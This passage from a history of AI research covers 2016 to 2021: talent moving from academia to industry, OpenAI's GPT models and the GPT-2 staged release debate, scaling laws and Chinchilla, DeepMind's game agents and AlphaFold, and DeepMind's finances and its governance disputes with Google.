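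They also tested other explanations. Universities that lost professors attracted as many holders of prestigious doctoral fellowships as before, so the best students had not gone elsewhere. Their graduates also founded as many ordinary software companies as before, which suggests that neither the universities nor their cities had declined in general. A loss of teaching is therefore the most likely explanation, although an observational study can't rule out every other cause.

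The effect on the number of founders was small. An average university in the sample produced about two AI founders every three years, so a 5% reduction means one fewer founder every thirty years. The study did not directly measure effects on research. Its results are more worrying for the leading departments, because they produced many more founders and the effect was stronger there.

Younger researchers were also moving to industry. The share of new AI doctoral graduates from North American universities who took industry jobs rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* attributes the rise in moves from universities mainly to young researchers joining firms that were at least twenty years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI was too young and too small to be in this group. People who moved earned 63% more than similar people who changed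 jobs within academia. They also produced over six times as many patents a year, but were only six percentage points more likely to patent anything, so a few people must account for most of the increase.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) also describes a growing flow of researchers into industry, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It compares the change in citations for researchers who moved with the change for similar researchers who stayed, over the same period. For example, if movers went from 10 citations a year to 16 while those who stayed went from 10 to 13, the extra three would be attributed to the move. By this measure, researchers became more influential at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry. One possible reason is that new employees still have academic work to publish, while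 their later work goes into products or remains secret.

### Where the ideas came from

In his reply to Musk, Brockman also listed the advances of the previous five years that researchers admired most. He set apart two working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota 2 program, and then named eight other advances.

| Advance | What it did | Where its creators worked |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognised objects in photographs | University of Toronto |
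| Variational autoencoder | Learned a compact description of data and used it to generate new examples | University of Amsterdam |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Generated images by training one network to fool another | University of Montreal |
| Neural machine translation | Translated whole sentences with one network | Google |
| DQN | Learned Atari games from the screen | DeepMind |
| WaveNet | Generated realistic speech | DeepMind |
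| Unsupervised translation | Learned to translate without matching pairs of sentences | Facebook |
| Progressive GAN | Generated sharp, detailed images | Nvidia |

Three of the eight advances came from universities, two from DeepMind and none from OpenAI. Brockman was defending OpenAI's record, so he had every reason to include its work. He pointed out that OpenAI had since hired Sutskever, who was behind AlexNet and the translation work, and Diederik Kingma, who was behind the autoencoder. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs as a student, had also worked there briefly. OpenAI could therefore have strong researchers without having produced many of the field's main ideas.

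The list also omits the transformer, the idea that mattered most to OpenAI's future. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, had published it in June 2017, seven months before Brockman wrote. Earlier language networks usually read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer uses a technique called attention to compare all the words with one another, and GPUs can do these comparisons in parallel. Attention came from a 2014 paper on translation, written mainly at the University of Montreal. Brockman missed the transformer, so other people's judgements from the time about who was ahead in ideas also deserve some caution.

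The transformer's creators trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight GPUs, which a good university department could have managed. That figure leaves out failed attempts, and Google's researchers could run many more of those than a university could. But AlphaZero had used thousands of TPUs, and the transformer's much smaller needs show that a lack of chips was not yet keeping universities out of every important area.

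In February 2018 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and the University of Washington published ELMo. Until then, most programs had represented each word with one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. ELMo used a language model to calculate a different list for each sentence, which improved results on a wide range of tasks. Google's BERT overtook ELMo that October. Google's researchers hid some of the words in a text and trained a transformer to fill them in from the words on both sides, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Training the larger version took four days on 64 of Google's own TPU chips.

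OpenAI and DeepMind contributed more to reinforcement learning, through DQN, PPO and their joint work on human preferences. Development of the basic tools was spread across more organizations, and in January 2020 OpenAI adopted Facebook's PyTorch as its standard deep learning software.

Google was arguably the leader in ambition, computing power and ideas combined. It owned DeepMind and employed most of the transformer's inventors. But its lead in ideas was hard to keep because its researchers published them. OpenAI, with about a hundred people, built its first GPT model on the transformer within a year of the transformer's publication.

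## Language models at OpenAI, agents and protein folding at DeepMind, 2018 to 2020

At the start of 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind both expected general intelligence to come from training programs by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and both were using large amounts of compute on games. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's most important system wrote text, and DeepMind was about to win a protein-folding contest for the second time. OpenAI's move to language models began with a paper by four people.

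### GPT and next-word prediction

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are common words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in real text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.10, the error is 2.30. Raising the probability to 0.20 lowers the error to 1.61. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Learning grammar reduces the error, but so does learning some geography, which helps the model finish "The capital of Peru is".

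In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described OpenAI's first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It was a transformer with 12 layers and roughly 100 million weights, trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers chose books for their long continuous passages. An alternative dataset of about the same size had its sentences shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph leads to another.

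After the model had learned to predict text, Radford and colleagues trained it further on labelled examples of a particular task, a step called fine-tuning. For multiple-choice questions, they combined the passage and question with each possible answer in turn, and trained the model to give the combination with the right answer the highest score. Three passes through the examples were usually enough. The model set records on 9 of 12 tests. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from a previous best of 77.6%. On one of the smallest datasets, with 2,490 examples, it scored 56%, below the 61.7% reached by an older type of network.

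Google's BERT overtook GPT within months. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, which helps with understanding text but makes the model awkward to use for writing. OpenAI kept training its models to predict text from left to right, although the BERT paper had reported that reading in both directions worked better for models of the same size.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its design was nearly the same as that of the first GPT, but it had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, OpenAI used only pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, and only if the link had at least three points from other users.

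The bigger change was that researchers used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. Web pages already contain translations, summaries and answered questions, so a model that predicts them well must learn something about those tasks. A researcher could therefore give GPT-2 a text whose natural continuation was the answer and let it continue. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper, plots GPT-2's scores for reading comprehension, translation, summarising and answering questions against model size.

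GPT-2's scores were uneven. It guessed the last word of a passage correctly 63% of the time on the LAMBADA test, compared with 59% for the previous record and over 95% for people. It answered only 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly. OpenAI had filtered other languages out of the training data, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could translate a little. Its prose was more impressive than its scores. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

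### The staged release

OpenAI did not release the full GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the data, the training code and the large model's weights. OpenAI quoted the warning in its Charter that it would publish less in future, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss what to do.

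| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's writing, about 250,000 for each model size and setting, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for lending unreleased models to researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

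*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents the four steps as OpenAI's plan from the start, but in the February post OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in an update from May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's position.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the fine-tuning of language models, wrote the next day that academic language researchers had responded largely negatively. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity, he wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Packt Hub collected some of the complaints from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor, told OpenAI that it was doing "opposite of open". Mark Riedl,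 another AI researcher, called GPT-2 good work, but thought that withholding it made the work look even better than it was and stopped anyone from replicating it.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, made the most detailed criticism of the process. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before other researchers could examine it, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. OpenAI had also listed possible harms without seriously estimating how likely they were. It had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. But no manufacturer can fix the public's willingness to believe a fake article, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

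Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, accepted that some knowledge should stay secret, but in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* he argued that GPT-2 did not qualify. He distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt photographs, so he thought the best defence against a deceptive technology was to make it widely known. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

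The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The ease of production weakens the comparison with Photoshop, because a person still had to edit each photograph, while a language model could write a different message for every reader at almost no cost. Public awareness could also do harm that Zhang's argument leaves out, since people who learn to doubt fake articles may start to doubt real ones.

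OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse, including on public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns before. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly just after the publicity in February, but showed little technical understanding, and that OpenAI found no instance of anyone doing it. This is decent evidence about amateurs, but governments and organised criminals don't plan on open forums, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

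Outside researchers who tested the larger versions of GPT-2 found more cause for concern. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model had written. In the final round, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public. A group at the Middlebury Institute in California fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist, and got usable propaganda for each.

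OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector also correctly classified 95% of human posts, it would catch 95 of the fakes but wrongly flag 495 real posts. Only about one flagged post in six would be fake. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their copy, partly to show that they could. OpenAI accepted that secrecy no longer worked and released the full model in November. Larger models from other developers were already available, but OpenAI wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged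 release.

OpenAI made some concessions to its critics. It shared the large versions with four research organisations, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult. They did not accept the argument, made by the creators of a similar model called GROVER, that releasing a powerful text generator helps the people building defences. They replied that release also helps attackers and that the defences have weaknesses.

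It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse, but GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing. The episode showed that a laboratory could hold a model back and keep its reputation, as EFF had feared. Later developers found staged releases hard to control. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

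### A law for the size of a model

In January 2020 OpenAI published the best argument yet for building something much larger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest about as big as GPT-2, and measured the error *L* of each on text it had not seen. When a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough, its error depends on the number of weights *N* like this:

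*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and *N*c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights, *N*c/*N* is about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives an error of 2.30. Doubling the model to 3 billion weights multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, which brings it to 2.19. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 10.0% to 11.2%. That is a small improvement for twice the size, and halving the error would take a model about 9,000 times larger. But each doubling reduces the error by the same proportion, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that it must flatten out eventually.

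Similar formulas hold for data and for compute, but the shape of the network hardly matters. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the error of GPT-2's design, which has 48. With these formulas, a laboratory could train small models cheaply and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying to train it. The formulas could not predict what the large model would be able to do with that skill.

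Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data.

### GPT-3

OpenAI followed this advice. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented a model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

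| Model | Weights | Training text | How people gave it a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 2018 | About 0.1 billion | 7,000 books | Fine-tuning on labelled examples |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | A prompt |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages | A prompt, often with 10 to 100 examples in it |

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI added books and Wikipedia and used the better sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered crawl.

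The paper's title refers to the examples in the prompt. A user might write three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would continue with the French. It works out the task from the prompt without any change to its weights, and larger models gain more from examples. On a quiz called TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, a record for systems that cannot look anything up. On LAMBADA, it scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several. It did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because one is not enough to reveal the pattern.

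Earlier that year, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling the size of a model improved the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 points, and had concluded that vastly more hardware and data "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues responded with GPT-3's LAMBADA results, which beat the record by 8 points without examples and 18 with them. This was a good answer on LAMBADA, but on other tests GPT-3 still trailed smaller models that had been fine-tuned. It scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, for instance, against 36.6% for a Google model with 11 billion weights.

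Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute as six operations per weight for each token. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, nearly five times what OpenAI Five had used for Dota 2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. A bug left some test questions in the training text. OpenAI found the mistake too late and decided that retraining was not feasible, so it estimated how far the overlap had inflated each score. On most tests the effect was very small.

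OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights in stages or otherwise. It offered access through the paid interface that opened in June.

### How DeepMind corrected the advice on data

Two years later, DeepMind showed that GPT-3 had too many weights and too little training data for the compute used to train it. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

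They tested this against Gopher, DeepMind's own model, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and it needed much less compute to run because it was smaller.

The disagreement came partly from Kaplan and colleagues' decision to use the same step-size schedule for every training run and measure the error along the way. The step size usually shrinks during training, and a model's error falls noticeably as the steps become small. Midway through a long schedule, the steps are still large, so the error is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to stop there. This made short training runs look less effective than they were, and distorted the estimate of how the best model size changes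 with the computing budget. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and its ratio became a rule of thumb. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and disputed the reported margins of error, but the broad finding that models like GPT-3 were too large for their training data has held up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises error for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore train small models on far more data than the rule recommends.

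The central claim of the 2020 scaling law, that error falls predictably with scale, held up, and OpenAI relied on it in building GPT-3. The law was wrong about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

### AlphaStar and MuZero

While OpenAI was building language models, DeepMind kept working on agents. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. It first learned to imitate human games, then played in a league against many versions of itself, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. AlphaStar played the full game but needed human games to start from, unlike OpenAI Five, which had played a simplified version of Dota 2 and learned without them.

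AlphaZero could plan ahead only because programmers had given it the exact rules of the game, and most real problems don't come with exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (November 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learns a substitute for the rules. MuZero turns the screen or board into a list of numbers, then learns to predict how that list will change after each possible action, what reward will follow, and which moves look promising. It searches through these simulated futures as AlphaZero searched through real positions. The simulated positions don't have to match the real board, as long as they lead to good predictions. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on the Atari games.

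For anyone who thought intelligence meant planning and acting, this was real progress towards AGI, arguably more than a program that continued text from web pages.

### AlphaFold in 2018

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists could read a protein's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape could take years in a laboratory. Since 1994 they had tested prediction methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers hand out sequences whose shapes researchers have just measured but not published, so no team can look up the answer.

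The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the GDT is about 84. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

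DeepMind's first AlphaFold entered CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2018 and ranked first. It compared related proteins from many species to infer which amino acids probably lie close together, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* describes the network, which had 220 blocks of layers and learned from about 29,000 proteins to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids. A separate program then gradually bent a model of the chain until its distances agreed with the estimates.

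Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own method, reported in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that most academics he spoke to at the meeting were asking "What just happened?" They were shocked more by who had won than by how. DeepMind had taken the academics' ideas and carried them out better. Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago said in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that DeepMind's approach was broadly similar to that of other teams using AI, and *Deep Learning in Proteomics* notes that other groups produced the best model for some of the proteins.

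### AlphaFold 2

For the next contest, in 2020, DeepMind built what Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call a completely different model. A single network now predicted the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, so training could adjust every part of the network to reduce the error in the final structure. Much of the network used attention, a technique also used in GPT-3's transformer.

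The network keeps two tables, one of related proteins from other species and one of pairs of amino acids, and updates each using the other. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 9 apart, so the network processes pairs in groups of three to keep its estimates consistent. It then moves the amino acids, which all start at the same point, into a three-dimensional shape, and feeds the result back in to refine it over several rounds.

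Measured protein structures were in short supply, so DeepMind also used predicted ones as training data. It trained a network on the known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 others, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on both sets.

| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score | 52.8 | 244.0 |
| Summed z-score of the next group | 36.6 | 92.1 |
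| Median GDT on the hardest proteins | Just under 60 | 87.0 |

*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports z-scores, which measure how far a group was above the average entry, added up over many proteins. The number of proteins differed between 2018 and 2020, so the sums can be compared only within a year. DeepMind's total was 1.4 times that of the runner-up in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020. Its median GDT across all the proteins was 92.4, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). Jumper and colleagues put the typical error in the protein's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

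The judges agreed that AlphaFold 2's results were something new. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, reported in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of DeepMind's predictions were essentially indistinguishable from the measured structures. Andrei Lupas also had a practical reason to believe it, because AlphaFold's prediction had let Lupas's group solve a structure it had failed to solve for almost ten years. In 2020 DeepMind still listed two open problems, which were how several proteins join together and how proteins interact with DNA and drugs.

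DeepMind eventually gave away more of AlphaFold than OpenAI did of GPT-3. It published the 2018 method in *Nature*, with code, in January 2020. When it announced new results that November, it had no paper ready and was still exploring how to give others access. The paper and code followed in July 2021. A week later, DeepMind and a European public institute released predicted structures for nearly every human protein, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). Structures determined by experiment then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. In 2022 DeepMind extended the free database to almost all proteins known to science. Work on AlphaFold won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (*Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*).

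### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

Lack of ability is the least likely reason that DeepMind did not build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, almost half as much as GPT-3 needed three years later, and DeepMind's owner had more chips than anyone. DeepMind also knew about OpenAI's language models, since it discussed GPT-2 publicly in June 2019.

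One common explanation is that DeepMind believed in agents. On this view, words get their meaning from their connection to things people see and do, which researchers call grounding, and a program that has only read text cannot really understand it. DeepMind's research from the period fits this explanation. In 2017 one of its teams taught an agent in a simulated room to follow instructions such as picking up an object of a given colour, so that it learned words along with what they referred to. Brown and colleagues were answering sceptics who argued for grounding, one of whom, Angeliki Lazaridou, worked at DeepMind. As late as 2021 David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues there argued that learning to maximise reward could be enough to produce general intelligence, including language.

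These are insiders' views of intelligence from the time. They don't show that anyone at DeepMind considered building a GPT-3 and rejected it because of grounding, though people have inferred that since. OpenAI had also believed in agents. In 2017 Sutskever expected AGI to come from competition in simulated worlds, and three years later he was an author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI's researchers changed their minds as results came in. By 2020 Kaplan and colleagues could justify preferring language on the practical grounds that people can express most reasoning tasks in words and the world's text supplies plenty of data.

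*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, is the best insider account. The writer blames the way DeepMind judged success. A laboratory that values papers in elite journals above everything is unlikely to put very large resources into a project that may not produce one. Reviewers often rejected engineering work for lacking novelty, and GPT-3 was mostly engineering. Few of its authors had long academic records in machine learning. The writer also stresses that GPT-3 had no target. DeepMind could tell when it had beaten Lee Sedol or reached a GDT of 90, but nobody could say in advance how well a model had to predict web pages before it became useful.

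The writer knew DeepMind from the inside but wrote after ChatGPT had made the answer seem important, so the account mixes first-hand knowledge with hindsight. The point about targets is persuasive because it fits everything DeepMind was famous for. The point about papers is weaker because the GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, though OpenAI could not have counted on that.

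The essay's last explanation is that OpenAI was willing to put a large part of the organisation behind one uncertain run. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a workshop participant compared training GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different skills. DeepMind could organise large teams too, since the AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors and the GPT-3 paper has 31. The laboratories differed in what they would risk such a team on. OpenAI had reduced its risk considerably by building two smaller models first and using a formula that predicted how well the third would guess the next token. It was still gambling that better guessing would turn into useful abilities.

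A simpler criticism from outsiders, made in the LessWrong review of Hassabis's biography, is that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019. This is mostly hindsight, because OpenAI did not publish its scaling law until January 2020, and GPT-3 was the first strong evidence that following it would produce a broadly capable model.

It also treats DeepMind as the exception, when OpenAI's decision was the unusual one. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had all trained language models larger than GPT-2 by early 2020, and the biggest, Microsoft's, had 17 billion weights. None of them built one ten times larger than that before OpenAI did, although all three were richer than OpenAI and at least two had no special attachment to agents. The former DeepMind employee suggests that OpenAI did it because it had something to prove, since many people in 2019 saw it as a company without a clear focus.

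## Who paid and who controlled, 2016 to 2021

Before June 2020, neither laboratory earned much from outside customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for DeepMind. Donors paid for OpenAI until 2019, when investors, chiefly Microsoft, began funding it instead. The founders of both laboratories thought that no single company should control an AGI, but they needed a company's money to build one. They tried to limit their funders' control through contracts and boards.

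### What DeepMind cost Alphabet

DeepMind's accounts, which it filed with the British register Companies House, show its costs growing almost fivefold in four years.

| Year | Revenue | Staff costs | Total costs, roughly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40m | £105m | £164m | £127m loss |
| 2017 | £54m | £200m | £334m | £302m loss |
| 2018 | £103m | £398m | £573m | £470m loss |
| 2019 | £266m | £468m | £742m | £477m loss |
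| 2020 | £826m | £473m | £782m | £44m profit |

For the last three years, total costs are revenue minus profit or loss, so they include some interest and tax. The 2017 loss comes from Lanxon (2019), *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, which gives it for comparison with 2018. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* gives a 2017 loss of £281.9 million before tax.

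Staff accounted for 60% to 70% of DeepMind's spending each year. In 2017 Hassabis put the number of employees at about 700, which makes the average cost about £286,000 per employee, including pensions and travel. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, published after the 2019 accounts came out, reports about 1,000 employees, some paid more than $1 million a year. But DeepMind was finding computing expensive too, although its owner had more of it than almost anyone. Staff costs rose by only £70 million in 2019, while total costs rose by about £169 million. DeepMind attributed the increase in its administrative expenses mainly to technical costs, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020).

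DeepMind's revenue came almost entirely from other Alphabet companies. It helped cool Google's data centres, worked on Google's voice assistant and improved travel time estimates in Google Maps. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributes most of the 2019 increase to DeepMind's work as Alphabet's research arm. Because the prices were internal, Alphabet could decide how much of DeepMind's cost to record as a purchase and how much as a loss.

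DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020. Its costs rose by only about 5% that year, while its revenue more than tripled. If Alphabet had paid the same as in 2019, DeepMind would have lost about £517 million. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump in revenue. It may have done much more work for Google, but Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* quotes a CNBC source who said that the price of internal services "can be entirely arbitrary". The profit is therefore weak evidence that the research had begun to pay for itself.

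Alphabet covered the earlier losses with loans. DeepMind's 2018 accounts showed £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, £883 million of it owed to Alphabet. Its revenue of £103 million could not cover this debt, and it relied on written assurances of support for at least another year. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that an Irish subsidiary of Google waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan and its interest in 2019. Alphabet then promised one more year of funding. DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 totaled about £1.25 billion, three times what Google had paid for the company.

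Alphabet could easily afford to fund DeepMind, and the money gave the laboratory time to work on problems such as protein folding that had no obvious customer. But DeepMind needed Alphabet to commit new funding every year, which left it in a poor position to refuse Alphabet anything important.

### The secret ethics board

DeepMind's founders thought they had protected themselves when Google agreed to an ethics board at the time of the sale. The public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years later DeepMind still refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met, according to a Guardian article on the website of the Oxford Martin School.

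*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of what Google had agreed to. Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created any. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping the technology. Another said all three founders were on the board.

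If this is accurate, the founders would have been overseeing their own work, so the board was better at protecting DeepMind from Google than at protecting the public. The agreement also covered a technology that did not exist. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but the claim about the contract's legal strength came from one source. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it.

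In 2017 DeepMind set up a research unit to study the ethics of AI. In the post announcing it, quoted in AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), DeepMind said that all uses of AI should stay under "meaningful human control". Unlike the ethics board, the unit was public, but its job was research.

DeepMind's health work was a better test of its independence, because it involved a product that hospitals were already using. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. He appointed an independent panel to review the project and promised that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services. Britain's data regulator later found that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had broken the law in how it shared records with DeepMind.

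In November 2018, five days after Google announced its own health division, DeepMind said Streams would move there. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that the transfer would not let other Google products use the data. The promise about data was narrower than Suleyman's, because Streams itself was about to become a Google product.

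The review panel had little power over such decisions. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought it was mostly for show. According to people familiar with the matter, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise DeepMind openly. This openness was an advantage over the ethics board, but it did not prevent the transfer.

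### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

The founders also tried for years to make DeepMind legally separate from Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and one of OpenAI's first funders, to pledge $1 billion to help it become independent. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to an Axios article on Mallaby's biography.

Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have covered about one year of DeepMind's costs at the 2019 rate of about £742 million, or roughly $1 billion. DeepMind could have kept Google as a customer, but then it would still have depended on Google for almost all its revenue. After leaving, it would also have had to rent chips from Google or find them elsewhere. A smaller DeepMind could have survived longer, but probably not while competing with Google for researchers.

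DeepMind's managers proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-off and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. They argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they were working on, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Musk and Altman had made the same argument when they founded OpenAI to compete with Google. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

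Alphabet had little reason to agree. It owned all of DeepMind, had already absorbed more than £1 billion in losses, and by then regarded AI as central to its future. Hassabis's main leverage was his staff. Many felt more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook. But his leverage was limited because the founders received part of their money from the sale only if they stayed until a set date, which a source told Hodson Alphabet had pushed back by two years.

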